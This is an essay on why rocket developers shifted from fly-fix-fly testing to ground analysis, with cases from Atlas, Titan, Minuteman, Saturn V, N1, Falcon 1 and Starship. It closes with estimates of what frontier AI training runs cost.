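Gerrity told Congress that the program's cheaper testing included "literally millions of tests" on parts such as capacitors and resistors. He drew the whole effort as a triangle, with parts at the bottom, then assemblies, subsystems and captive firings, and at the tip the flights, which were all the public saw. Testing organizations had good reason to start with small parts, because they had traced two thirds of rocket failures to electronic components.

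Johnson describes how developers qualified parts for missiles and spacecraft by testing each type under vibration, vacuum and extreme temperatures to prove it could survive flight. They also trained and certified the workers who soldered connections, and had quality inspectors watch and record the work. The inspectors reported through their own channels, so a manager in a hurry couldn't easily overrule them. Companies traced each part from manufacture to flight.

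The remaining failures were often the kind that this work addresses. Johnson counts 13 failures in the Atlas D series, the first in the form meant for service. Five were random part failures, four were mistakes by personnel, two were engine problems, and two came from design flaws. Better parts and stricter procedures would have prevented more of these failures than further study of the design. The count probably understates the value of design analysis, though, since flights in the A, B and C series had already exposed many of the design faults.

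The parts program also used calculation. Gerrity explained that the Air Force set its target at 90 percent reliability for the whole missile because a higher figure would have cost too much. Meeting that target required 99.4 percent reliability from the airframe and 98.8 percent from the control system. Engineers could calculate where a part had to be better, but they could only find out whether it was by testing it.

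The Air Force now did far more work on the ground before each flight, but it still used fly-fix-fly and expected to find faults in flight. Gerrity said that at the start of flight testing, the program would go ahead as long as reliability was roughly 70 percent or above, while engineers worked on the remaining problems. Reliability tended to drop each time engineers moved to a more realistic setting, from parts to subsystems, then to a captive missile, and then to flight.

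Titan's launch from an underground silo better shows what analysis could do. Engineers didn't know whether a large liquid-fueled missile would survive the heat and noise of its own engines inside a concrete shaft. Colonel John McCoy, who directed the program, told the hearing that they calculated the conditions, tested models at one-sixth scale and fired a missile held down in the silo. On 3 May 1961 they launched one, with water in its second stage to save money and instruments in place of the guidance system. The measurements almost exactly matched the calculations, so McCoy expected to make few changes to the design. He said they would have fired more missiles if the data had been less complete.

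The savings from the calculation are hard to separate from those due to the models and the captive firing. Engineers needed the calculation to decide what the models should reproduce and where to put instruments, and needed the models to check the calculation. A high price per flight was a reason to invest in both.

Some faults could be found without a test. When German and Italian teams first joined their parts of the Europa rocket, a European project of the 1960s, the connecting rings had different diameters. Comparing the two drawings would have revealed the mismatch. Johnson reports that by the early 1960s American systems engineers were writing interface control documents, which specified how neighboring components had to fit and work together. Checking for such faults takes so little effort that it makes sense even when the machine is cheap.

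Formal hazard analysis came too late to explain how engineers prepared Atlas, Thor and the first Titans for flight. In 1963 the Air Force issued MIL-S-38130, a specification that required contractors to look for hazards and control them during design. By then it had flown most of the early test missiles, and it began to retire Atlas from service in May 1964. The Defense Department replaced the specification in 1969 with MIL-STD-882, a standard for all the armed services. The early losses may have influenced the people who wrote these standards, but the focus on hazards suggests they were also worried about people getting hurt.

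## The case that other pressures forced the change

In the mid-1950s, the Air Force's missile program lacked time more than money. "We have to buy time with money," said Trevor Gardner, the assistant secretary of the Air Force and the program's strongest advocate in Washington. Air Force Secretary James Douglas later told Congress that officials had to "subordinate the expenditure" to the urgency of the result. Johnson quotes both men to show how they justified concurrency. If they meant what they said, they had accepted in advance that they would lose missiles, and something other than the expense must have made developers more careful. Criticism from Congress, the arrival of an unreliable weapon in combat units, or explosions on the ground may have done so.

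### A program with money

Atlas became the Air Force's highest research priority in May 1954, and by September 1955 President Eisenhower had made ICBMs the country's top defense priority. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* (1964), this priority brought in funds before anyone had shown that the weapon would work or be worth its cost. That November, the Defense Department gave the program a separate budget and a shorter chain of approvals. Johnson reports that the average wait for an industrial facility contract fell from 251 days to 43 by 1958.

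The Air Force even paid for a second ICBM in case Atlas failed. Atlas had a skin of very thin steel that kept its shape only under gas pressure. The National Park Service's *First Generation ICBMs* recounts that skeptics feared it would crumple when the engines fired. In 1955 the Air Force therefore ordered Titan, which had two stages and a conventional structure. A few more test vehicles cost little compared with developing a second missile.

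The Air Force kept flying Atlas through repeated failures. The engines lost thrust on the first two launches, in June and September 1957, and five of the first eight missiles failed. Results were similar in the next two series, which ran until August 1959. Butz wrote *The USAF Missile Program, A Triumph of Orderly Engineering* for the program's tenth anniversary in 1964. He describes the day a fifth Atlas in a row exploded, six months before the missile was due to enter service. The secretary of defense called Schriever and the contractors to a meeting about "our" problem. Butz adds that congressional support "never flagged", but an anniversary article in an Air Force magazine was unlikely to dwell on disputes.

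Funding for the missile program did have limits. In 1956 Donald Quarles, by then Air Force secretary, rejected the program's operational budget and proposed dropping either Atlas or Titan. Gardner left, citing cuts to missile research. In November a revised plan removed four Atlas squadrons and slowed the buildup, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years’ Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*. In 1957 the government cut the program by $200 million, and that summer it reduced missile deliveries and delayed payments to contractors. Talk of canceling Titan ended only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October.

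At the invented price of $2 million per missile, plus $600,000 to launch it, $200 million would have covered 77 lost missiles, about twice the 38 outright failures the Air Force had recorded by May 1961. At $10 million per missile, it would have covered only 19. The 1956 cuts came before the Air Force had flown any Atlas, Titan or Thor, so lost missiles can't explain them.

Even a well-funded developer has reason to prevent losses that cost more than the analysis needed to prevent them. But the Air Force's funding makes it unlikely that it changed its methods because it couldn't replace the missiles it lost.

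### Unpredictable costs

Congress held hearings on the missile program in early 1959. In Johnson's account, they stemmed from other contractors' complaints that Ramo-Wooldridge had used its inside position with the Air Force to become a competitor, and had little to do with lost missiles.

Concern about runaway costs had begun earlier, inside the Air Force. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers often asked contractors for design changes in person, without paperwork. Procurement officers negotiating the contracts then found that the work under way didn't match the documents and that nobody had budgeted for the difference. A committee concluded in June 1956 that "almost everyone concerned" had cared more about working fast than about following regulations. That November Schriever agreed to submit cost estimates for such changes, and new procedures followed in February 1957, four months before the first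 Atlas flight.

Managers later built the same requirement into configuration control, and a project manager would reject any proposed change that came without an estimate. This let managers see what a change would cost while they could still reject it, though it did not in itself make a missile cheaper.

By 1962 economists at Harvard and at RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force, had shown how badly weapons projects overran. In RAND's study, the costs of six missile projects were more than four times the estimates, while overruns on other weapons averaged at least 70 percent. Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, wanted firmer estimates. His department began requiring a preliminary design, with drawings, specifications and a management plan, before approving full development.

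McNamara's requirement is a clear case of officials adopting prior analysis to control the cost of whole programs rather than to save test vehicles. The first projects selected for it included the TFX, a fighter aircraft that could survive its test flights. Air Force officers worried that the requirement would cause delays, and Colonel Jewell Maxwell cited an estimate that it would add six to nine months to the development of a medium-range missile.

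### Failures in public

The public saw many of the failures. Ohio State University Libraries' *The Atlas Mercury Booster Rocket* notes that publicity about lost Atlases gave the impression that American rockets always blew up. TIME's *Public Policy* counted 193 attempts since 1957 to launch American satellites, Atlases and Titans, and 118 of them, or 61 percent, succeeded completely. The count omits Minuteman, which first flew in February 1961, so it probably dates from about then.

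The total Gerrity gave Congress in May 1961 included Thor and Minuteman but not satellites. TIME published separate records for Titan and Minuteman in early 1963, soon after the government canceled Skybolt, a missile that bombers would have carried.

| Missiles | Launches | Complete successes | Partial successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Titan, Thor and Minuteman, to May 1961 | 231 | 159 (69%) | 34 (15%) | 38 (16%) |
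| Titan, to early 1963 | 64 | 45 (70%) | 15 (23%) | 4 (6%) |
| Minuteman, to early 1963 | 28 | 18 (64%) | 4 (14%) | 6 (21%) |

In a partly successful test, a missile can fall short of its planned range and still give engineers most of the data they wanted. In a war, the same missile would miss its target. Even a complete success may mean less than it seems to, because early test missiles flew without all their parts.

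The Air Force had told Congress that its missiles were nearly 80 percent reliable, but its own officers doubted that figure. In April 1960 Colonel Ray Soper, one of Schriever's deputies, called it "optimistically inaccurate" and put the true figure at 56 percent. In the spring of 1961 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on missile reliability and concluded that the test schedules had been too optimistic.

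### A weapon that might not work

Ramo-Wooldridge had calculated that a missile needed to succeed in 90 percent of tests to work half the time in war. By the same proportion, a missile that succeeded completely in 69 percent of tests would work about 38 percent of the time in war. This rough estimate suggests that a missile could pass most of its tests and still fail more than half the time in war.

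Brigadier General Charles Terhune, who had been Schriever's technical director, doubted in April 1960 that the missiles could "represent a true deterrence" while they had known shortcomings. In October 1960, Strategic Air Command told Air Force headquarters that in the year since it received its first Atlases, it had had "zero probability" of launching one and hitting a target. It also asked for many more B-52 bombers, so it had an interest in making the missiles look bad.

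A deterrent doesn't require every missile to work. If three missiles each have a 38 percent chance of working and they fail independently, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one will work. The Air Force could therefore make up for low reliability by buying more missiles, so low reliability can be a problem of cost. But if every missile has the same faulty valve, buying more helps little, and the Air Force has to find the fault.

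Unreliability also mattered less before the missiles entered service. Soper recalled that the operational commands at first saw the ballistic missile as "more a psychological weapon than anything else". A missile meant mainly to impress an enemy can fail some of its tests and still serve its purpose, at least if the enemy doesn't learn how often it fails. Once Strategic Air Command had to assign missiles to targets, it needed to know how many would arrive.

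Two engineers who had helped run the program for Ramo-Wooldridge told Butz that missiles needed strict quality control because they had smaller safety margins than aircraft, with no crew and no backup systems. These reasons would apply even if the missile were cheap.

### Explosions on the ground

An Atlas and a Titan each exploded at Vandenberg in 1960 while crews were loading liquid propellant. Atlas crews had to load liquid oxygen shortly before launch, so even a practice countdown could destroy the base and kill the crew.

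Leveson writes that four of the 71 missiles in the Atlas F fleet, the version stored upright underground, blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. The fleet entered service in late 1962, so these losses occurred by about mid-1964. The accidents explain system safety better than they explain the rest of the ground work, because they harmed people and bases whether or not the missile would have flown well.

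Danger on the ground could also leave faults undiscovered until a missile was needed. Terhune pointed out that aircraft crews push for repairs because they want to stay alive, but with missiles he saw a tendency to leave the equipment alone "so it won't blow up".

One remedy was to use propellants that could stay inside the missile. GAO found that these had significant advantages over the propellants in Atlas, Thor, Jupiter and the first Titan. Scientists had recommended work on them in August 1957, but GAO found evidence that a slow decision had delayed the first squadron of the improved Titan by five months. Minuteman's solid fuel also needed no loading before launch.

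### The order of events

If one of these pressures caused a change in method, it should have come before the change. The table lists the main changes alongside events from the same period.

| Period | Events | Changes in method |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | No Air Force ballistic missile had flown | Power called for thorough firings on the ground before flight |
| 1956 to early 1957 | Overruns on undocumented design changes | Cost estimates for changes |
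| 1957 to 1959 | Repeated flight failures; first Atlases entered service | Configuration control on Minuteman, autumn 1959 |
| 1960 | Explosions at Vandenberg; complaints from Strategic Air Command | Configuration control on Atlas; further testing and process improvements |
| 1961 to 1962 | Senate hearings; McNamara's cost controls | General rules for configuration control; preliminary design before approval |
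| 1962 to 1964 | Atlas F explosions in silos | Safety specification, 1963 |

The cost of each flight fits the policy of 1955 best, because Power cited it. It explains the changes of 1959 and 1960 less well, since missiles had been single-use from the start. I know of no evidence that the price of a missile jumped just before configuration control began. Aircraft prices did rise steeply. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the price of a B-52 rose from about $2.5 million for early versions to at least $8 million by 1962, but the Air Force could keep flight-testing it because the plane was reusable.

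A constant price can still explain a later change if developers needed time to learn how many missiles they would lose. In 1955 they could only guess how many faults the design contained and how easily they would diagnose them. By 1959 they had seen many missiles fail. In the earlier formula, learning from those failures is like raising *F* or lowering *s* with *c* unchanged, and either would make analysis worth more.

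The Senate hearings in the spring of 1961 came too late to have started most of the changes. The Air Force introduced configuration control on Minuteman in autumn 1959, and an Atlas under the new system flew in September 1960. In November 1960 a board that included Strategic Air Command recommended more testing and better control of quality and configuration. Officers may have acted to head off criticism they expected, and the hearings probably helped the new methods spread, but the missiles' future users had complained before the hearings began.

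The arrival of missiles in combat units fits the changes of 1959 and 1960 better, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the flight failures, which happened at about the same time. The explosions of 1960 came early enough to have influenced the safety specification of 1963, but some of the Atlas F losses may have come after it.

### Why Minuteman got more analysis

Minuteman fits poorly with the view that expensive test missiles lead to more analysis. Butz called it the most efficient of the missiles, both in the warhead weight it could deliver per dollar and in maintenance. He gave no price for a single missile, but if losing a Minuteman cost less than losing an Atlas, the Air Force should have been more willing to find its faults through test flights. Instead, it put Minuteman under configuration control more than a year before the first flight and applied the new methods to it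 more consistently than to any earlier missile.

This is partly because Minuteman came later. Boeing, which assembled and tested the missile, brought procedures for reviewing changes from its commercial and military aircraft. This kind of control was therefore useful even to developers whose prototypes survived their tests. Colonel Samuel Phillips, who managed Minuteman, quickly saw that he could use the procedures to control costs as well as designs.

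The size of the planned force mattered too. If repairing a fault costs $100,000 per missile, the repair costs $10 million for 100 missiles and $100 million for 1,000. That $100 million would pay for 50 test missiles at $2 million each. A cheap missile that the Air Force buys in large numbers can therefore justify more analysis than an expensive one it buys in small numbers. The relevant cost is repairing the whole force, which has little to do with whether a test destroys one missile.

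Solid fuel gives the original account some support. Engineers could test-fire an Atlas or a Jupiter on the stand and then fly the same missile, but a solid-fuel motor burns only once, so it can't be fired before its flight. Inspection and control of manufacturing have to provide some of the assurance that a test firing gave for liquid-fuel missiles. Minuteman may have been cheaper than Atlas, but more of its tests were destructive.

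The results don't clearly show how much the tighter control achieved. Johnson reports that Minuteman met its cost and schedule targets, and he credits both configuration management and the simpler solid-fuel design. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported expected savings of more than $90 million in Minuteman production, which it attributed to good management. But by early 1963 Minuteman had failed outright in 6 of 28 launches, against 4 of 64 for Titan. If the two had been equally likely to fail, Minuteman would have done this badly by chance only about one time in 25. However, Titan had been flying two years longer, so its engineers had had more time to remove faults.

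### Whether the cost acted through Congress

Someone who thinks the cost of each flight was decisive can reply that this cost led to the criticism from Congress. TIME reminded readers that "misses do cost millions", and a series of cheap failures would have attracted less attention. The cost may also have contributed to the unreliability. Butz notes that each production aircraft often makes several flights before the Air Force accepts it, in addition to the flights made during development. If missile flights had been as cheap, Strategic Air Command would probably have received a more reliable weapon, and senators would have had less reason to hold hearings.

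This is plausible, but the investigators mostly blamed haste. Both the Senate subcommittee and a Defense Department study of May 1961 criticized the test schedules. Even at the same price per missile, a later service date would have left time to fly more tests and correct the faults they exposed. The Air Force had chosen the early date, and it had the money to replace the missiles it lost.

Skybolt's cancellation also suggests that officials did not judge every lost missile by its price. One of the most prominent reasons given for canceling it was its failed early flight tests. TIME pointed out that three of the last five Minuteman tests had been at least partial failures, yet the United States continued to rely on Minuteman.

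## The case for making failure cheaper

The first two explanations take the cost of a lost missile as given. Rocket developers have also tried to lower the cost of learning from failure by breaking engines on the ground instead of in flight, flying fewer but more complete rockets, and building rockets cheap enough to lose.

### Bombs in the F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket. Early versions tended to destroy themselves through combustion instability, in which pressure waves swept around the combustion chamber about 500 times a second, sometimes with swings larger than the chamber's normal pressure.

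Engineers couldn't solve this problem by calculation. Whether a wave grows or fades depends on how the fuel breaks into droplets, how the droplets evaporate and mix with oxygen, and how the burning gas disturbs the incoming spray. In *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, Oefelein and Yang (1993) still considered data from full-scale engine tests the most reliable guide to design, three decades after the problem arose.

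The engineers concentrated on the injector, a metal plate about a meter across that sprays fuel and liquid oxygen into the chamber. Between January 1959 and May 1960 they ran 44 full-scale tests on rough, heavy hardware that was cheap and easy to alter. Combustion became unstable on its own in 20 of them. An all-out effort called Project First began in October 1962 and accounted for about 2,000 of the F-1's roughly 3,200 full-scale tests. Its engineers tried 14 patterns of injector holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, which are metal dividers that project from the injector to obstruct the waves.

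An engine might run smoothly only because nothing had disturbed it. Waiting for a rare disturbance to start pressure waves could take hundreds of firings, just as proving a missile's reliability could take hundreds of flights. The engineers therefore created the disturbance themselves by setting off a small bomb in the chamber within about a second of the engine reaching full thrust. The bomb held 13.5 grains of powder, less than a gram, and produced a pressure wave about as large as the chamber's normal pressure. By the end of the program, the engine had to damp the wave within 45 milliseconds.

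Project First began with three injectors, none of which could recover from the bomb. The design chosen in June 1963 took 108 milliseconds on average to recover, and its January 1965 successor took 46. Small changes could have large effects. In one series of tests, tilting the oxygen jets beside the baffles by about eight degrees cut the recovery time from roughly 60 milliseconds to less than 13. The final design met the limit consistently, and the F-1 qualified for crewed flight in September 1966. No F-1 failed on any of the Saturn V's 13 flights.

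Theory and small-scale work helped. Researchers at Princeton found with a model motor that burning too close to the injector sustained the waves, so the F-1 engineers enlarged the fuel holes to move the burning downstream. But most of the work was trial and error on something cheaper than a rocket. AI developers do the same when they use proxy runs. With five engines to a rocket, 2,000 engine tests in flight would have used 400 Saturn Vs. At $135 million each, the estimated cost of the first one, those rockets would have cost $54 billion. Johnson puts the cost of the whole Apollo program up to the first landing at more than $19 billion.

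### Flying the whole Saturn V

Von Braun's team planned to test the Saturn V in flight one stage at a time. On the first flight only the first stage would fire, with dead weight in place of the others. The second flight would add a live second stage, and a later flight would add the third. Engineers who make only one major change between flights have a good idea where to look when something fails.

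George Mueller, who took over NASA's human spaceflight office in September 1963, decided that testing the Saturn V stage by stage would take too long and cost too much. NASA had asked for $5.75 billion for the year, and an influential senator wanted the figure below $5 billion. Mueller came from Space Technology Laboratories, where he had worked on Air Force missile programs that were adopting all-up testing, in which every stage is live from the first flight. On 31 October, he ordered the same for the Saturn V in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963).

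*Stages to Saturn* (Bilstein, 1980) reports that the order moved the first crewed flight from the seventh launch to the third, saving four launches. Von Braun remembered a larger saving, recalling in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that at least ten uncrewed flights had seemed necessary before Mueller arrived, and NASA made only two. The first Saturn V and its spacecraft together cost an estimated $180 million. At that price, four launches would have cost $720 million and eight about $1.4 billion, though flights with dummy stages would have cost less.

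Von Braun's senior engineers were shocked. Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V program, showed Mueller models of the Saturn V and the far smaller, simpler Minuteman, built to the same scale, and explained how much more could go wrong with the Saturn V. Mueller replied, "So what?" But under the stage-by-stage plan, a rocket carrying water in place of its upper stages would be shorter than the real one and would bend and fly differently. Filling dummy tanks with liquid hydrogen would give the right shape, but then the engineers might as well burn the hydrogen.

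All-up testing wastes a lot of hardware if the lower stages are unreliable. If each of three stages works 90 percent of the time, the third is lost untested on 19 percent of flights. If each works half the time, that rises to 75 percent. Mueller's plan therefore depended on very thorough ground testing. F-1 engines, for example, ran for an average of 650 seconds on a test stand before flights that needed them for about 150.

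The first Saturn V flew on 9 November 1967, as Apollo 4, and met all its main objectives. Its third stage restarted in orbit, as a Moon mission would require. Von Braun told Rudolph afterwards that he had never thought such a flight possible on the first try. Much of the trouble had come earlier, on the ground. In March a briefing listed 1,200 problems with the rocket, and a countdown rehearsal that should have lasted about a week took three weeks.

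During the Apollo 6 flight in April 1968, the rocket vibrated lengthwise, a problem engineers call pogo. One of the second stage's five engines failed, and the shutdown signal meant for it also went to a working engine. The third stage reached orbit but failed to restart.

Temperature readings led engineers to a broken fuel line in the failed engine's igniter, and readings from the third stage pointed to the same fault there. The engineers then tested the lines at pressures, flow rates and vibration levels beyond anything they expected in flight, and the lines survived. When they tested eight lines in a vacuum chamber, all eight broke within 100 seconds. In the earlier ground tests, the liquid hydrogen had been cold enough to liquefy the surrounding air, which damped the vibration and hid the fault until the flight.

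Flying all the stages helped engineers diagnose the problem. Under the old plan, the third stage would still have been inert on the second flight, and they would have had only one broken line to study. They redesigned the line, used helium to damp the pogo vibration, and tested both fixes on the ground in August. In December, the next Saturn V carried three astronauts around the Moon.

Mueller's all-up testing reduced the number of flights but put more hardware at risk on each one, so a failure on an early flight would still have been extremely expensive. According to Missouri S&T's *George Mueller*, he acknowledged that if all-up testing had failed, it would have ended the whole Apollo program and ruined his reputation.

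### The Soviet N1

The N1, the Soviet Union's Moon rocket, also flew with all its stages live from the start, but without the same ground testing. Its first stage had 30 engines, and to save time and money, its developers never built a stand to fire them all together. They couldn't fire each engine before its flight because some of its valves worked only once, so they fired a sample from each batch and flew the others.

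| N1 launch | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 1969 | A fire broke out and the control system shut down the engines after about 69 seconds |
| July 1969 | An engine's pump exploded at liftoff, and the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad |
| June 1971 | The rocket rolled out of control within a minute |
| November 1972 | The first stage broke up after about 107 seconds, shortly before it would have finished firing |

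All four flights ended while the first stage was still firing, so their live upper stages were wasted. A full firing on a test stand would probably have exposed some of the faults in the engines and their control system. It would have been less likely to reveal the roll on the third flight, which came from the exhaust interacting with the surrounding air under the moving rocket.

The lack of a test stand was not the only reason the N1 failed, since the program also started late and had less money than the Saturn V. Its engineers were making progress, and for the next flight they had new engines that they could fire on the ground before launch. But the government stopped the program in 1974, before that flight.

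### Falcon 1

SpaceX tried a third approach and built rockets it could afford to lose. Its first rocket, the Falcon 1, sold for about $7 million a launch, and its first three launches failed.

In March 2006, fuel leaked past a corroded nut and caught fire, and the engine shut down after about half a minute. A year later, propellant sloshing in the second stage's tank sent the rocket out of control. SpaceX's engineers had identified sloshing as a risk but thought it too small to justify baffles in the tank. On the third flight, in August 2008, the first stage struck the second just after they separated, because its new engine still produced a little thrust after shutdown. Air pressure at sea level had masked this thrust in ground tests, much as liquid air had protected the Saturn's fuel lines.

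Musk had put about $100 million into the company and had planned to pay for three launches. SpaceX had just enough money and parts left for a fourth, and another failure would probably have ended the company. The telemetry had made the cause of the collision clear, and the fix was to wait slightly longer between engine shutdown and stage separation. The fourth Falcon 1 flew eight weeks after the collision and reached orbit. That December, NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station.

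At the advertised price, the three lost rockets were worth about $21 million, a fifth of Musk's investment. Much of the rest presumably went on developing the rocket and paying staff, including during the 28 months between the first and third flights. A low price per rocket was therefore not enough to make failure affordable. Analysis can also cost less than losing even a cheap rocket. On the second flight, baffles would have cost far less than another rocket, and the next flight did not come for another 16 months.

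### Starship

Starship is SpaceX's attempt to build a very large reusable rocket. It has two stages, a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage called the ship. A launch tower with two mechanical arms is meant to catch both when they return.

| Year | Flights | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 and 2 | SpaceX lost both stages each time |
| 2024 | 3 to 6 | The ship reached space every time and made controlled splashdowns on the last three flights; the tower caught a booster for the first time |
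| 2025 | 7 to 11 | SpaceX lost three ships in a row, then completed two flights as planned; the tower caught two more boosters |
| 2026 | 12 to 15 | A larger version flew in May and reached orbit in September; the tower caught a ship in November |

On the latest flight, Flight 15, the ship spent about 22 hours in orbit before the tower caught it on 14 November, according to Engadget's *SpaceX successfully catches Starship after launch for the first time* (2026). The booster had exploded over the Gulf of Mexico the day before. Once SpaceX can regularly recover both stages, Starship will regain the main advantage of an aircraft prototype, which is that it survives its tests. IBTimes UK's *'Holy Grail of Spaceflight'* cautions that SpaceX has shown it can recover a ship but not yet that it can routinely reuse one.

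Payload Research, a space industry analysis firm, estimated in early 2024 that a complete Starship cost about $90 million to build. SpaceX had spent more than $15 billion on the Starship program by the time it had flown 11 of the rockets, according to company filings cited in Telegraph India's *SpaceX invests over $15 billion in Starship in push for airline-like rocketry*. At $90 million each, those 11 rockets would account for about $1 billion, or 7 percent of the total. This leaves out the vehicles SpaceX built but never flew, including a ship that blew up in a ground test in June 2025.

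Delays in testing Starship may have cost SpaceX more than the rockets it lost. The company spent $3 billion on Starship research and development in 2025, or about $58 million a week. At that rate, it would have spent about $400 million in the seven weeks between losing a ship that January and flying again. That is an upper limit on the cost of the delay, because much of the development work would have gone on anyway. But even a quarter of that amount would exceed the price of the rocket.

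### What the Starship losses revealed

The first flight, in April 2023, tore up the concrete under the launch mount. Musk said afterwards that SpaceX had already begun building a water-cooled steel plate to protect the ground. The plate wasn't ready, and data from an earlier engine firing had wrongly suggested that the concrete would survive one launch. SpaceX already knew about the hazard and had designed the remedy, so it mainly learned that it should have waited for the plate.

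Flight 7, in January 2025, was more informative. SpaceX concluded that the ship had vibrated several times more strongly than in ground tests, which caused propellant leaks and then a fire. SpaceX made changes but lost the next ship in March at almost the same point in its flight. This time it blamed a hardware failure in one engine. SpaceX had to fix the first problem before it could find the second.

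Musk explained the loss of the Flight 15 booster within a day, in a post quoted by Hot Air's *Here's Why the Flight 15 Booster Catch Was Abandoned* (2026). He wrote that its engines had slightly underperformed and it had run short of fuel. He proposed better engines and a software change to shut them down about a second earlier on the way up. He added that newer designs had already made this booster obsolete, so its loss would not delay the program. He has an interest in making the loss look minor, and The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026) reported that SpaceX was still investigating the root cause.

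Flights also improved parts that had not failed outright. After Flight 14, SpaceX added fasteners for the heat-shield tiles and used curved tiles over much of the ship, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Targets Nov. 13 for Starship Flight 15 Double Catch* (2026). On the next flight, three of the satellites the ship released carried cameras to photograph the shield, so engineers could look for damage before deciding whether to bring the ship back over land.

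### Costs to other people

Others bore some of the damage from SpaceX's failures. The first Starship launch scattered concrete around the site and started a fire in a neighboring state park. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, kept Starship grounded during the investigation and required 63 corrective actions. The second flight took place seven months after the first.

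The two ships that broke up in early 2025 dropped debris near Caribbean islands and under busy air routes. After the second breakup, the FAA briefly stopped departures at several Florida airports. About 240 flights were late or had to change course, including more than two dozen that diverted. For Flight 9, the FAA nearly doubled the length of the zone that aircraft had to avoid, to about 1,600 nautical miles.

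The financial loss may have been small. If each of the 240 disruptions cost an airline and its passengers $10,000, the total would be $2.4 million, less than 3 percent of the estimated price of the rocket. The risk that debris might hit an airliner is much harder to price. The people exposed to that risk had no say in the test, so a developer's savings from failing early aren't enough to determine whether the test was worthwhile.

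### When it pays to fail

Making failure cheaper works when test articles are cheap, telemetry is good, rebuilding is fast and the harm is contained. The first three conditions reduce the cost of losses in the break-even formula, but the formula does not include harm to other people.

A test article has to be cheap relative to its developer's budget. By the figures above, a Falcon 1 cost less than a tenth as much as a Starship, yet three losses nearly put SpaceX out of business in 2008. In 2025 it lost three Starships in a row and kept going. The developer also has to survive as many losses as there are serious faults to find, and it can't know that number in advance.

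Good telemetry lets engineers work out the cause of a failure, as the temperature sensors did on Apollo 6, but engineers also have to recognize that something is wrong. Apollo 4 had pogo vibration at a level that caused little alarm, and five months later, on Apollo 6, the vibration was severe. Cheap tests are much less useful for finding faults when the test still appears to succeed.

The F-1 engineers could redrill an injector and fire it again, whereas almost two years passed between the N1's second and third flights. Having the next vehicle ready saves time only if engineers can install the fix before it flies. Otherwise, the developer loses a second vehicle to a fault it already understands, as the Air Force did with Thor's turbopumps.

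Contained harm is the hardest condition to meet by spending less on each vehicle. A test stand keeps an exploding engine away from the public, and the Flight 15 booster diverted out to sea when it detected a problem. Neither precaution would protect someone on board. KIOS's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026) reports that a version of Starship could land astronauts on the Moon as early as 2028. SpaceX will have to find the faults that could kill them before they fly, even if it can replace the ship cheaply.

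## What a frontier training run costs and what a failed one loses

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that xAI spent $490 million on computation to train Grok 4, a model released in July 2025. The estimate is uncertain because Epoch based it mainly on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague". The same money would buy five Starships at an estimated $90 million each.

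In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of the final training run for 45 models, each among the ten largest of its time by computation. Their estimates included electricity and the share of the hardware's value used up by the run. They found that the cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

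Growth may have slowed a little since. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch's data to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023. This means the cost has about doubled each year. If it had grown 2.4 times a year, it would be about 18 times GPT-4's. But Poleg's comparison includes only models with an Epoch cost estimate, so it may omit the largest recent ones.

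I know of only one training-cost estimate for a leading model of 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $500 million to $1 billion, but doesn't say who made the estimate. The calculation assumes 100,000 chips running for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, expects the next model to need 400,000 chips. A run of the same length with that many chips would cost roughly $2 billion to $4 billion at the same prices.

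No reliable figure exists for most other closed models. Epoch AI leaves the amount of computation blank for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and marks its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "Speculative".

### Working out the price

The price of a run depends on how much arithmetic it needs and how fast the chips get through it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

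cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second. Utilization is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice, which is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

Grok 4 is the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 35 percent utilization, a run of that size takes about 400 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour cost $800 million. Other assumptions give very different answers:

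| Utilization | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 936 million | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 35% | 401 million | $600 million | $800 million | $1.2 billion |
| 57% | 246 million | $370 million | $490 million | $740 million |

Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilization for ordinary training and a compute price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Within those ranges, the cost of the same run varies almost fivefold.

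The bottom row matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which starts from 246 million chip-hours instead of a count of operations. To do 5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, xAI would have needed 57 percent utilization, which seems too high given that Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3 in 2024. xAI may have trained partly with less precise numbers, which chips process faster. With the higher peak speed that Denain and Wu use for such training, utilization would be 37 percent. Epoch's figure for the operations or the hours may also be wrong.

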